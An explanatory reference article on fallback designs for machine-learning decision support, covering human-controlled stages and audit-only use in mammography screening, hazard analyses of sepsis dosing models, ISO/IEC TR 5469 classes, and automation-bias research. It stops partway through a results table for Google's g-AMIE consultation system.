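# Fallback designs for machine-learning decision support: human-controlled stages and audit-only use

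## Decision-support systems, their stages and the smaller roles a model can take

A decision-support system is software that helps people make decisions about individual cases, such as whether to call a patient back for more tests or grant a loan. In a machine-learning system, the central part is a model, a mathematical function that a computer has fitted to past cases. Such models make mistakes that are hard to foresee, and sometimes nobody can show that a model is safe enough to decide cases by itself. Its builders can then give it a smaller role, called a fallback design, in which people make the decisions or the model only examines decisions that people have already made.

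Breast cancer screening programmes, for example, have given similar models quite different roles. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes the German programme. Staff take four X-ray images (mammograms) of each woman, and two radiologists read them independently. If either finds something suspicious, the two readers and a head radiologist discuss the case at a consensus conference. If the suspicion remains, the programme recalls the woman for further examination, perhaps by ultrasound or magnetic resonance imaging. Between July 2021 and February 2023, radiologists at 12 sites could use a model called Vara MG as part of this process.

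A model could enter the routine at four points. It could help gather information, for example by retrieving a woman's earlier mammograms. It could analyse the new images and produce a suspicion score or outline a suspect area. It could decide whether the programme recalls the woman or lets her wait for the next screening round. Or it could carry out the decision by issuing the letter and booking the appointment.

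### Four stages, each with its own level of automation

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) set out the standard version of this division in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. Their framework, which doesn't involve machine learning, divides work into four stages: information acquisition, information analysis, decision and action selection, and action implementation. Designers can set each stage anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic, independently of the others. For example, a screening programme might fully automate image retrieval but leave the recall decision entirely to people.

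*Algorithms in the court*, a survey on the perceived fairness of automated judging, describes what each level would involve in a courtroom. At the low level of information acquisition, the computer gathers and displays material and offers filters. At the full level, it gathers, filters and ranks the material without displaying any of it. Control over one stage does not bring control over the stages before it, since a judge at the full level might still write every verdict while depending on a selection that he or she could not inspect.

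In the decision stage, a person or system selects one course of action for a case. The boundary between this stage and analysis can be clear. When a patient enters hospital, staff compare lists of the patient's medicines, and *AI-Based Automation for Medication Reconciliation* classes spotting discrepancies as analysis and resolving them as decision selection. The boundary is less clear in mammography. An outline around a suspect area may look like analysis, but a radiologist who accepts it has little left to decide.

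Parasuraman and colleagues held that designers should choose levels of automation chiefly by their effect on human performance, because automation changes the work that remains for people. Reliability and the cost of bad outcomes were secondary criteria. Later experiments have tended to find that the risk to performance rises once automation reaches the decision stage. Many medical devices do reach that stage, for instance by reporting whether a disease is present. *Role of AI in clinical decision-making* (2025) classified 104 machine-learning devices that the US Food and Drug Administration approved between May 2021 and April 2023. In 52% of them, the user has to confirm or approve the information or decision that the device provides. Another 27% supply information for clinicians to rely on, and only 21% supply a decision that needs no confirmation. Macquarie University's *How machine learning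 supports clinician decision making* gives IDx-DR, a system for detecting diabetic eye disease, as an example of a device that supplies a decision, since a general practitioner can refer a patient on its result without interpreting the retinal photographs. An approval establishes the role a maker intends for a device, but not how much checking clinicians do in practice.

### Full automation and the fallback designs

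Under full automation, the model's output takes effect without a person deciding the case. A programme can fully automate some cases and leave the rest to people. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* describes a trial by Elías-Cabot and colleagues in which the software labelled every examination it rated low risk as normal, with no human reading, while the others went to double reading with the model's support.

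The first main fallback design is the human-controlled stage, where a person makes the decision and nothing takes effect without it, whatever the model does at other stages. In the Swedish MASAI trial, radiologists read every mammogram. According to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, the model sent low-risk cases to one radiologist and high-risk cases to two, and also helped them detect suspect areas. The model therefore determined how many radiologists read each case, so anyone who calls a system human-controlled has to specify which decision the person controls.

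The second design is audit-only use, in which the model examines decisions people have already made and reports on them, but makes no decisions itself. Its two forms differ in whether the decision can still be changed.

In a check before effect, the model examines a single decision after a person has made it and before anyone acts on it. Vara MG includes such a check, which its makers call a safety net. The radiologist first reads the examination without help from the model. If the radiologist finds nothing suspicious but the model has rated the images highly suspicious, the software raises an alert and outlines the region concerned. The radiologist must then reconsider and either accept or reject the suggestion. This kind of alert is called a flag, which is a signal that a person's decision may be wrong. Vara MG also tags examinations it rates highly unsuspicious as "normal" in the radiologists'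 worklist. This tag is not an audit, because it appears before the radiologist has judged anything, so one product can combine an audit with a more influential role.

A flag can also go to someone other than the first reader. In the study *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the model's result. Cases that the model gave its top risk score of 10 then joined the list for a consensus meeting.

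A retrospective audit examines decisions that people have already acted on, either individually or as a pattern. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) went back to the screening images of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers, which are cancers found between screening rounds. On review, radiologists saw signs of cancer in 37 of the mammograms, and a model scored every case. Audits like this can guide training or reveal a recurring kind of miss, but they come too late to change the reading each woman received.

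Only the retrospective audit leaves the original decision unchanged. An audit done before the decision takes effect is meant to change some decisions, and it can change them for the worse. For example, a radiologist who had rightly cleared a woman may recall her because of a false flag.

### Errors of the model and errors of its users

Three measures describe how often a model or a reader is right. Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whose examinations the model or reader marks as suspicious. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whose examinations are cleared. Positive predictive value is the share of women with examinations marked as suspicious who have cancer, and it depends heavily on how common the disease is.

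Suppose that 6 women in 1,000 have cancer, close to the rate that the German sites detected, and that a model has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. Among 1,000 women, it will on average mark 5.4 of the 6 with cancer and 49.7 of the 994 without it. Its positive predictive value is then 5.4 / (5.4 + 49.7), or about 10%, so about nine in ten of the women it marks do not have cancer, even though it classifies 95% of all the women correctly. Because cancer is rare, most of the women whom human readers recall do not have it either. Of the 19,330 women whom the German sites recalled, 2,881 (14.9%) had breast cancer.

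Accuracy figures for a model alone leave out what happens when people use it. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or its lack of a warning, instead of checking for oneself. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes a definition by Mosier and colleagues that distinguishes omission errors, where people miss a problem because the machine gave no warning, from commission errors, where they follow a wrong instruction. In an experiment reported in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, participants missed 28.7% more prescribing errors when the software failed to raise alerts than when they worked with no such software.

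### Five safety objectives

Five objectives serve here as tests of any design, whether full automation or a fallback.

1. A model error alone cannot cause harm. With the German safety net, a false flag leads to a recall only if the radiologist accepts it and the consensus conference then upholds the suspicion.
2. People notice errors in time. A missed cancer may stay hidden until a woman has symptoms or attends her next screening, so a programme needs an earlier signal, such as a sudden change in how often the model and the radiologists disagree.
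3. Switching the model off leaves a safe service. German radiologists could read any examination in their ordinary viewer, without the model. In the trial by Elías-Cabot and colleagues the radiologists' workload was 63.6% lower, according to the abstract on cancer.fr; a programme that had cut its staff to match could not return to full human reading overnight.
4. An identified person can decide and answer for the decision. The radiologists at a consensus conference can clear a woman whom the model has flagged. A signature from someone with no time or information to question the result would not meet this objective.
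5. Total harm is no greater than under existing practice. The MASAI trial tested part of this by counting interval cancers, and HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives the rates as 1.55 per 1,000 women with the model and 1.76 with ordinary double reading. A full count would add the harm from needless recalls and biopsies.

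This list is the reference's own and has no official standing, but parts of it have precedents. *Real-World and Regulatory Perspectives of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging* says the risk of autonomous medical software depends on who monitors and responds to events, whether a back-up exists, and where the software runs. For surgical robots, *The robotic PIANO* asks that every automated function have declared failure modes, a handover plan, override rights and an accountable supervisor. The FAA's *Automation*, a design standard from the US aviation regulator, requires that users have meaningful tasks at every level of automation, because people cannot stay aware of a system's state passively. This requirement is relevant to both the second and fourth objectives, because a person who has lost track of a system can neither notice its errors nor answer for its results.

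### How the objectives relate to safety engineering

Engineers in other fields have long used a broader set of strategies. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) applies four of them to learned models. It defines safety as reducing both risk and epistemic uncertainty where the possible outcomes are severe enough to count as harm. Risk is the expected loss from the outcomes, which one can calculate when their probabilities are known. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, including ignorance of those probabilities.

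The distinction matters because training addresses only half of the definition. For a model $h$ that predicts an outcome $Y$ from inputs $X$, the risk is $R(h) = \mathbb{E}[L(h(X),Y)]$, where $L$ is the penalty for a wrong prediction. Training minimises the average of $L$ over past cases. That average can be a poor estimate of the risk if new cases come from a different population or resemble few of the past ones. Even a model with the lowest possible risk can do badly on the small number of cases in one clinic.

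The table lists the four strategies. The last column, which pairs them with the objectives, is an interpretation that goes beyond what Varshney and Alemzadeh propose.

| Strategy | Engineering example | Form in machine learning | Closest objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherently safe design: exclude the hazard | An airship without hydrogen | Models that people can interpret; inputs with a causal link to the outcome | A model error alone cannot cause harm |
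| Safety reserves: build in a margin | A structure that can bear more than its design load | A limit on how far risk can exceed the best achievable under worst-case assumptions | Total harm is no greater than under existing practice |
| Safe fail: stay safe when the system fails | A fuse; a dead man's switch on a train | A reject option: the model gives no prediction and a person takes the case | Switching the model off leaves a safe service |
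| Procedural safeguards: add measures outside the core function | Audits, training, posted warnings | Interfaces that guide and warn users; open data | People notice errors in time; an identified person can decide and answer |

Varshney and Alemzadeh apply inherently safe design to the model itself. A fallback design applies the same idea to the decision process around the model, leaving the model unchanged but ensuring that its output cannot settle a case without human review. Audit-only use relies heavily on procedural safeguards, which work only as well as the people who follow them. For example, a correct flag does not help the patient if a tired radiologist dismisses it.

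The reject option usually triggers when a case lies near the boundary between two predicted classes. Where training cases are scarce, however, distance from that boundary is a poor guide to how reliable a prediction is. Varshney and Alemzadeh therefore recommend that a person always examine cases with rare combinations of features. This is practical in a screening programme but too slow for a system that must respond within milliseconds.

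Researchers in system safety argue that no one can make a model safe apart from its setting. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) draws on the engineer Nancy Leveson, who holds that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. She analyzes hazards, which are states of the whole system that lead to an accident when outside conditions are bad enough. In screening, one hazard is that a woman with a visible cancer leaves the process without anyone looking at her images. Designers can turn this hazard into a constraint that a radiologist must read every examination, however accurate the model is.

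Dobbe's example of a missing constraint is a fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016, in which the car's Autopilot system did not brake for a truck crossing the road. A person was nominally in control throughout, and Tesla stressed that drivers had to stay engaged, but US accident investigators found that the design let the driver disengage for long periods. Dobbe concludes that the vision system needed to be either redesigned to detect such predictable situations or restricted to uses where its errors could not create a hazard. A fallback design is such a restriction, and its success depends on the staff, their time and their authority as much as on the model.

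## Establishing that the decision stage cannot be made safe

Giving a model a smaller role can deprive patients or customers of the improvements it would have made. Its builders therefore need a documented finding that they could not show the model to be safe at the decision stage for a stated use and setting. They can reach that finding in five steps.

1. Map the workflow, including what people do before and after the model produces its output.
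2. List the hazards that can arise at the decision stage.
3. Derive a requirement from each hazard, worded so that a test could fail it.
4. Try to meet each requirement by changing the model or limiting its output.
5. Record which requirements remain unmet, and why.

Builders can easily miss the third step. In *Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems*, Laher, Brackstone and colleagues (2022) compared the practice of two healthcare manufacturers with AMLAS, a method for deriving a model's requirements from hazards in the wider system. One manufacturer had built a model that acts as a second reader for mammograms, and the other a model that predicts which patients will need emergency care. Neither explicitly derived requirements this way, and they mostly inferred safety from performance figures such as sensitivity, which can hide poor results for a particular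 type of patient.

### A hazard analysis for sepsis treatment

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's abnormal response to an infection. Doctors treat it partly with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), but the best doses remain uncertain. *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Lawton and colleagues, 2021) works through the procedure for a model that recommends these doses.

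They adapted an earlier model trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to choose the actions that bring the highest total reward. The training data came from MIMIC-III, a public database of hospital records. At each step the model picks one of 25 combinations of five fluid levels and five vasopressor levels. It earns 15 points if the patient survives for 90 days and loses 15 if the patient dies, with smaller rewards along the way based on organ function and blood lactate.

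In the workflow the team mapped, a doctor proposes doses, then sees the model's recommendation and makes the final decision, and nurses give the drugs. Most advisory systems show their recommendation first. The team reversed the order so that a later trial could measure how much the model influences doctors' decisions.

Two safety engineers, two machine-learning engineers and an intensive-care consultant then used a method called SHARD to look for hazards. It applies five guidewords (omission, commission, early, late and incorrect) to each flow of information. For vasopressors they found six hazards: no drug, an unnecessary drug, the wrong drug, a wrong dose, a sudden change between consecutive doses, and a delay. They left out "early" because researchers were still studying whether earlier treatment helps.

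The team traced each hazard back to its possible causes. They found 19 for a sudden change of dose, including a kinked line, a nurse's miscalculation and test results from the wrong patient. Five were in the model's design or training. Another was that the model could recommend a sharp change and the doctor could accept it, for example through automation bias, so giving the doctor the final say did not remove the hazard.

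The main requirement was that sudden changes in the recommended dose should be "close to clinician practice". Five supporting requirements covered the model's inputs, reward, training penalties and tuning, and the choice of patients. The team counted a change as hazardous if it exceeded 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute, which corresponds to moving between no drug and the highest dose level in one step. Among 2,160 test patients, clinicians had made such changes for 60 (3%), while the original model recommended such changes for 756 (35%).

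To reduce this figure, the team added the relative change in dose to the model's inputs. They also added a term to the quantity that training minimises:

$$\lambda \max(|V| - 0.75,\ 0)$$

Here $V$ is the recommended dose minus the previous dose, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is zero for changes up to 0.75 and grows beyond that. After retraining, the model recommended a hazardous jump for 170 patients (8%).

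Jia and colleagues concluded that the retrained model now met the main requirement. This is debatable, because the requirement gave no figure for "close" and the model's 8% rate is nearly three times the clinicians' rate. The model would have failed a requirement that its rate be no higher than the clinicians'.

A penalty during training only discourages a bad recommendation. A fixed limit outside the model could block every jump above 0.75, including those that patients needed. It also wouldn't prevent the other hazards, because a model can reach a wrong dose in small steps. The team presented a full argument for only one of the six vasopressor hazards and left the argument for fluids undeveloped, so their work couldn't establish whether the whole decision stage was safe.

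The list of hazards may also be wrong, because staff often work differently from the way analysts imagine. *A Framework for Assurance of Medication Safety using Machine Learning* (Jia, Lawton and colleagues, 2021) therefore recommends comparing the predicted causes of error with patterns in hospital records. It cites accidents with unmanned aircraft such as Watchkeeper, where the causes differed greatly from those in the initial safety analysis.

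### Testing the AI Clinician on past records

In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) examined several hazards together. They applied AMLAS to the AI Clinician, another reinforcement-learning model that recommends fluids and vasopressors for sepsis. Clinical experts defined four scenarios in which a dose was probably much too low or too high. The researchers then searched 984,269 decision points in MIMIC-III for patients in each condition.

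| Patient's condition | Hazardous action | Decision points with this condition | Share where clinicians took the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low blood pressure | No vasopressor and little or no fluid | 29,089 | 54% |
| High blood pressure | Maximum vasopressor | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| Low blood pressure and low central venous pressure (a rough sign of too little fluid) | No fluid | 661 | 54% |
| Normal blood pressure, high central venous pressure and a large build-up of fluid | Maximum fluid | 9,409 | 37% |

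In three of the four scenarios, the AI Clinician recommended the hazardous action less often than clinicians took it. In the fourth, which had only 661 decision points, the difference was not statistically significant. Across all four, clinicians took 21,489 hazardous actions and the model recommended 20,079. The researchers then retrained the model with a 30-point penalty for each hazardous action, which reduced its total to 18,929, 12% below the clinicians' total.

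The retrained model would meet a requirement to make fewer of these errors than clinicians, but not a requirement to avoid them altogether, because it still made nearly 19,000 recommendations that the experts had defined as hazardous.

Tests on past records put no patient at risk. They can expose a bad model, as they did with the 35% rate of dose jumps, and show whether retraining changed a particular behaviour. But Festor and colleagues counted hazardous recommendations in the training data, using the same four definitions they had used for the penalties. The improvement is therefore weak evidence about new patients, and we can infer little from it about other hazards. The researchers mention that they had not yet covered one such hazard, giving rapid fluid infusions to patients with heart failure.

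Some of the clinicians' hazardous decisions may have been correct. Doctors sometimes keep blood pressure high on purpose in patients who have had bleeding around the brain, and the data probably included some dying patients whose low blood pressure doctors had chosen not to treat. Clinicians also left low blood pressure untreated more often in less ill patients, perhaps because they judged that those patients could tolerate it. The records rarely show such reasons, so the comparison may make the clinicians look worse than they were.

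The researchers did not test whether patients had better outcomes after the decisions they classed as safe. They call their approach necessary but not sufficient, and the original AI Clinician a proof of concept that nobody should use as it stands.

### Four reasons why a requirement can remain unmet

Sometimes a model fails a test, as the original sepsis model did. In other cases, no available test can show whether the model is safe, or people could not prevent harm even if the model tested well. This section separates four reasons for concluding that a decision stage cannot be made safe, because they call for different remedies.

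#### No agreed right answer

Experts do not agree on the best doses for sepsis, so testers have no agreed dose to compare the model's choice with. Experts can agree that some choices are clearly dangerous, and Festor and colleagues based their scenarios on such choices. A model that avoids those choices may still choose badly in the many cases where experts would disagree.

Existing practice is a flawed substitute because a model that matched clinicians perfectly would reproduce their mistakes, and a better model would appear to deviate from the standard. Jia and colleagues used it as their benchmark for dose changes, although they also cite evidence that current sepsis treatment is suboptimal.

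#### Too few cases to bound a rare error

Suppose that a model makes a dangerous error in a share $p$ of cases and that the cases are independent. The chance of seeing no error in $n$ cases is $(1-p)^n$. The upper 95% bound on the error rate is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

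By the rule of three, a team needs about 30,000 cases without an error to show that the error rate is below 1 in 10,000. If one error occurs, the upper bound on the error rate rises to about $4.7/n$, and the team needs roughly 47,000 cases. The sepsis study had only 2,160 test patients, so even a perfect result would have left open an error rate of 0.14%, or about 1 in 720.

The cases must also be independent and of the relevant kind. Successive decisions about one patient resemble each other, so a million decision points contain much less information than a million patients would. Relevant cases can be rare. Only 661 of the 984,269 decision points in the AI Clinician study combined low blood pressure with low central venous pressure. At that rate, a team would need about 45 million decision points to find 30,000 such cases. Retraining restarts the count, because the earlier cases tested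 a different model.

#### Unknown outcomes for actions never taken

A lender who refuses an applicant never learns whether that person would have repaid the loan. Similarly, hospital records show what happened after the dose a patient received, but not what would have happened after the dose the model recommended.

Researchers try to fill this gap with off-policy evaluation, which uses records of one decision-maker to estimate how well another would have done. One common method gives each recorded patient a weight:

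$$w = \prod_t \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\mu(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

At each step $t$, the numerator is the probability that the model would choose the recorded action $a_t$ for a patient in condition $s_t$, and the denominator is the probability that clinicians would choose it. The estimate is the weighted average of the patients' outcomes.

If the model always picks a single dose, one mismatch with the clinician's dose reduces a patient's weight to zero. If clinicians' doses match the model's one time in five, independently at each of ten steps, about one patient in ten million will match throughout. Practical methods reduce this problem by adding assumptions, but they cannot recover the effect of a dose that clinicians never gave.

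Festor and colleagues reported estimated values of 99.5 for the original AI Clinician, 90 for the retrained version and about 0 for clinicians. These figures depend on the reward the researchers chose and are not survival rates. The retrained model's score also includes the new penalties. A trial in which doctors follow the model for some patients would give direct evidence, but it would expose those patients to the model's errors. Jia and colleagues therefore present their analysis as a way to reduce risk before a pilot study and a randomised trial.

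#### Errors that nobody could notice in time

Norepinephrine, a common vasopressor, has a half-life of seconds or minutes, so a dose change can affect a patient before anyone reviews it. Errors that cause harm more slowly, such as a missed cancer, can also go undetected.

Better evidence of accuracy may show that errors are rare, but it does not give staff a chance to correct the ones that occur. The remedy usually lies in the process around the model. In the sepsis workflow, existing safeguards included infusion pump alarms and nurses who raised concerns with the doctor. If such safeguards are too slow to catch a particular error, the process does not meet the requirement that people notice errors in time, however well the model performs on past cases.

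### How ISO/IEC TR 5469 classes AI components

Engineers who build protective systems for machinery, such as emergency shutdowns, face a similar decision. Their field, functional safety, covers the part of safety that depends on these systems working correctly. In 2024 two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, published a technical report on AI in this field, ISO/IEC TR 5469. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is an identical edition.

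The report gives an example classification with two axes. One is the technology class, which depends on whether developers can meet the safety properties that an application needs. Developers can build and review a Class I component under existing functional-safety standards. For Class II, those standards are not enough, but additional methods can provide what they lack. For Class III, no known set of methods would reduce the risk sufficiently.

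The other axis is the usage level, which describes the component's role.

| Usage level | Role of the AI component | Is there a recognised route for Class III? |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside the safety-related system and can make its decisions automatically | No |
| A2 | Works inside the system but cannot make its decisions automatically, for example when it diagnoses faults | No |
| B1, B2 | Helps engineers develop the system, with (B1) or without (B2) automated decisions in the resulting function | No |
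| C | Lies outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | No |
| D | Lies outside the safety function and cannot affect it, because of separation and control of its behaviour | Yes, through existing risk-reduction concepts |

For fallback designs, the difference between A1 and D matters more than the difference between A1 and A2. Isolating a Class III component from the safety function gives it a recognised route to safety, but only removing its power to decide automatically does not. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes a level D design in which a model forecasts how leaking hydrogen will spread, to help operators understand the situation. A separate emergency shutdown system, built with conventional logic, protects the site whether or not the forecast is right.

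The sepsis model is not isolated in this way, since the doctor sees its recommendation just before choosing the dose. The comparison is only an analogy, because the scheme covers technical safety functions, not clinical judgement.

In KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, German occupational-safety researchers André Steimers and Thomas Bömer objected that the usage levels in a draft of the scheme ignore the actual risk of the application. An AI component in a minor protective device could thus have the same level as one in a chemical plant. They also noted that the technology classes depend only on conformity with functional-safety standards, which barely dealt with AI. A Class III label may therefore reflect gaps in the standards as much as weaknesses in the technology.

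The successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to fill some of those gaps. Specialists in AI and functional safety are writing it together, according to BSI, the British standards body. Its three parts cover requirements, guidance and examples. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German project notice for the first part, specifies that engineers should use the requirements together with existing functional-safety standards. The comment period on a committee draft of the third part closed on 11 April 2026, according to the project record for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. If the new specification supplies methods that the 2024 report lacked, a component could leave Class III without any change to the model.

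### The objection that the model is merely untested

A developer might object that "cannot be made safe" often means only "not yet tested". The sepsis work gives this objection some support, since Jia and colleagues cut the rate of dangerous dose jumps from 35% to 8% with two changes to the model, and further work might have cut it more. TR 5469 also limits its conclusion on Class III to what experts knew "at the time of publication". A team that declared a model unsafe after one round of tests could deprive patients of a useful tool for years.

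The objection is right about the wording, but it does not justify putting the model in charge of decisions, because patients face the same danger whether a model has failed a test or nobody has tested it. To make the finding precise, the builders should distinguish requirements that the model failed from those they never tested, date the finding, name the model version, and specify what evidence would overturn it.

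An entry for the sepsis model might read: "2021, retrained version, 2,160 past patients. Hazardous dose jumps occurred in 8% of patients, compared with 3% under clinicians. The requirement is not met until the rate on new patients is no higher than the clinicians' rate." A colleague who disagreed would know which figure to challenge. Each of the four reasons needs a different kind of evidence.

| Reason the requirement remains unmet | Evidence that could overturn the finding |
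|---|---|
| No agreed right answer | An agreed clinical standard, or a trial that measures outcomes such as survival |
| Too few cases to bound a rare error | Enough independent cases of the relevant kind, all with the same version of the model |
| Unknown outcomes for actions never taken | A controlled trial in which staff carry out some of the model's choices |
| Errors that nobody could notice in time | A change to the process, such as a dose limit or an alarm, and a test showing that staff can then act in time |

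More testing on past records would help mainly with the shortage of cases. If the obstacle is that outcomes are unknown, another year of such tests will probably bring the developer no closer to an answer.

The finding also does not mean that people decide more safely than the model. Clinicians made more of the hazardous decisions than the AI Clinician did, even if they had good reasons for some of them. The record should include the error rate of existing practice where anyone has measured it, because that rate indicates how much harm might continue while the model stays in a smaller role.

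## Choosing the stage at which the model stops

When a model stops before the decision stage, its builders still have to choose what it passes to the person who decides. The four-stage division is only a rough guide to that choice, because some analyses, like the outline on a mammogram, leave that person little to decide.

A more reliable method is to list every item the person receives from the model and work out which choices went into producing it. Most items are of four kinds, which the table illustrates with an invented patient who has had a cough for three weeks.

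| What the model passes on | Example | What the model has already settled | What the clinician still has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw findings | The patient's answers about the cough, fever and weight | Which questions to ask and which answers to include | Interpret the answers, then choose an action |
| An assessment | "Probably pneumonia" | What the answers mean | Check the assessment, then choose an action |
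| Ranked options | X-ray first, antibiotics second, waiting third | Which actions deserve attention, and in what order | Compare the options and perhaps add one |
| One recommendation | "Order a chest X-ray today" | Which action to take | Accept, change or reject it |

Raw findings and assessments come before the decision stage, while ranked options and recommendations belong to it, even if the clinician is free to ignore them. Going through the items one by one also turns up recommendations that a workflow diagram can miss, such as an order form that the software has already filled in.

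Each step down the table saves the clinician work when the model performs well, but may leave the clinician less able to cope when it fails. Psychologists have tried to measure this trade-off.

### The evidence for stopping before action selection

In 2014 the engineering psychologist Linda Onnasch and three colleagues combined the results of 18 experiments in which people worked with two or more designs of an automated system. They counted a design as more automated if it covered later stages of the work or did more within a stage. Most of the experiments simulated tasks such as process control or aviation.

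Few of the experimenters had reported the size of their effects, so the team worked with ranks. For each experiment they ranked the designs by degree of automation and again by how well people performed. Two designs received different performance ranks only if the experimenters had found a statistically significant difference between them. The team then calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between two rankings that runs from −1 to +1. With ties in performance, the usual formula is

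$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{(C + D)(C + D + T)}}$$

Here $C$ is the number of pairs of designs in which people did better with the more automated one, $D$ is the number in which they did worse, and $T$ is the number of ties. If people do worse with the most automated of three designs and equally well with the other two, then $C = 0$, $D = 2$ and $T = 1$, which gives $\tau = -2/\sqrt{6}$, or about −0.82. The size of the drop in performance does not affect $\tau$.

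While the automation worked, more automation was associated with better performance (an average of +0.51 across 16 experiments). After it broke down and people had to do the task by hand, those who had worked with more automation did worse (−0.34 across nine experiments). They also tended to be less aware of the state of the system (−0.29 across 11 experiments). Researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder.

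Six of the experiments compared a design that stopped at analysis with one that also selected an action. The correlations were stronger in these experiments, at +0.68 for routine work and −0.90 after a breakdown. Onnasch and colleagues concluded that the harm is most likely when automation goes beyond analysis to action selection, probably because choosing actions keeps people aware of what is going on. They advised designers to keep staff involved in choosing and carrying out actions if those staff may have to take over.

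This is the main experimental support for cutting a pipeline just before the decision stage, but the −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks. Only two of the six experiments measured manual performance after a breakdown, and the same three researchers in Berlin ran both. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports one of them, in which 56 engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system, either unaided or with one of three aids. One aid diagnosed faults, another also recommended actions, and the third carried out the actions once the student confirmed them. Students had trouble resuming manual control only after using the third aid. So in that experiment, manual performance dropped one stage later than the boundary the pooled figure is supposed to mark.

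### The dispute over complex work

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study operators of complex plants, doubt that the pattern applies to real work. They pointed out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the 18 experiments had used anyone other than students. In those four, the correlations for routine performance were −0.82, 0, 0 and +1. Only one of the four had tested people after a breakdown, and it found no relationship. Several airlines had defined fixed levels of cockpit automation but later abandoned them, because pilots combine autopilot functions in ways that do not form a single scale.

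Jamieson and Skraaning then tested the idea on professionals. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), licensed nuclear operating crews followed realistic procedures in a full-scope simulator of a power plant. The crews' awareness of the situation improved as automation increased, the opposite of the predicted effect. They found no effect of automation on workload or on how crews handled failures.

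Three of the four researchers behind the meta-analysis joined a reply, *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues). Their main objection was that the study tested a failure of the plant rather than of the automation. The crews faced a faulty valve while the computerised procedures that supported them kept working, and a working aid would be expected to help with such a fault. The study also lacked a measure of routine performance and had only eight crews in each condition, perhaps too few to detect a difference. Its awareness test measured whether crews knew which readings were important, not whether they knew the current values. The crews' own ratings did suggest that they felt further out of the loop with more automation.

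The reply shows that the nuclear study did not refute the effect, but it adds no evidence that the effect occurs among professionals, which Wickens and colleagues accept is an open question. Builders who expect staff to take over when the model is switched off have reasonable grounds for stopping the model before action selection, but the correlations can't be relied on to predict how much safer their own clinic or control room will be.

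### Status displays and recommendations

The breakdown figures in the meta-analysis describe what people did after the automation stopped. When a machine-learning model fails, it more often keeps running and gives a wrong answer that looks like its right ones. For that case, it is better to compare two kinds of aid when both give wrong answers.

Manzey and colleagues describe two such comparisons. In 2001 Sarter and Schroeder gave pilots in a simulator one of two aids for dealing with ice on the aircraft. One was a status display that showed whether the ice was on the wings or the tailplane, and the other also recommended what to do. Both aids helped when they were correct, but when they were wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, especially if the aid gave a recommendation. Pilots often followed a wrong aid even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. Rovira and colleagues found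 a similar pattern in 2007 in a military command task, where wrong advice harmed performance most when the aid named one best decision.

The Berlin students followed wrong diagnoses about as readily when the aid stopped at the diagnosis as when it went further. In earlier experiments with the same task, between 21% and 75% of participants acted on a wrong diagnosis, mostly without checking all the readings that would have shown it was wrong.

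A model's diagnosis can mislead people almost as directly as a recommendation, particularly if each diagnosis has one standard treatment. Stopping the model at an assessment seems to limit the damage mainly when the person still has a real choice of response.

### g-AMIE and the drafted decision

Google's g-AMIE, a research system for medical consultations, passes on almost everything a model could. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*. They wanted a chatbot to interview patients while a licensed physician remained responsible for every diagnosis and treatment. The work runs in four steps:

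1. A dialogue agent interviews the patient by text. It first takes a general history, then draws up possible diagnoses and asks questions to tell them apart.
2. A second agent, the guardrail, reads each reply before the patient sees it. If the reply contains individual medical advice, the guardrail rewrites it, making up to three attempts.
3. A third agent writes a note with the patient's account, any measurements, an assessment and a plan. It also drafts a message telling the patient the diagnosis and next steps.
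4. A physician reads the transcript, note and message on one screen and can edit the note and message. The physician then either authorises the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

The physician can do the last step at any time after the interview, so nobody has to supervise the conversation live.

The team tested this arrangement on 60 invented cases. Actors played each patient three times, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The human interviewers had the same instructions to withhold advice and wrote the same kinds of notes and messages. Experienced physicians then reviewed all the drafts without knowing who or what had written them, and a separate group of physicians rated the results.

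| Measure | g-AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews free of individual medical advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
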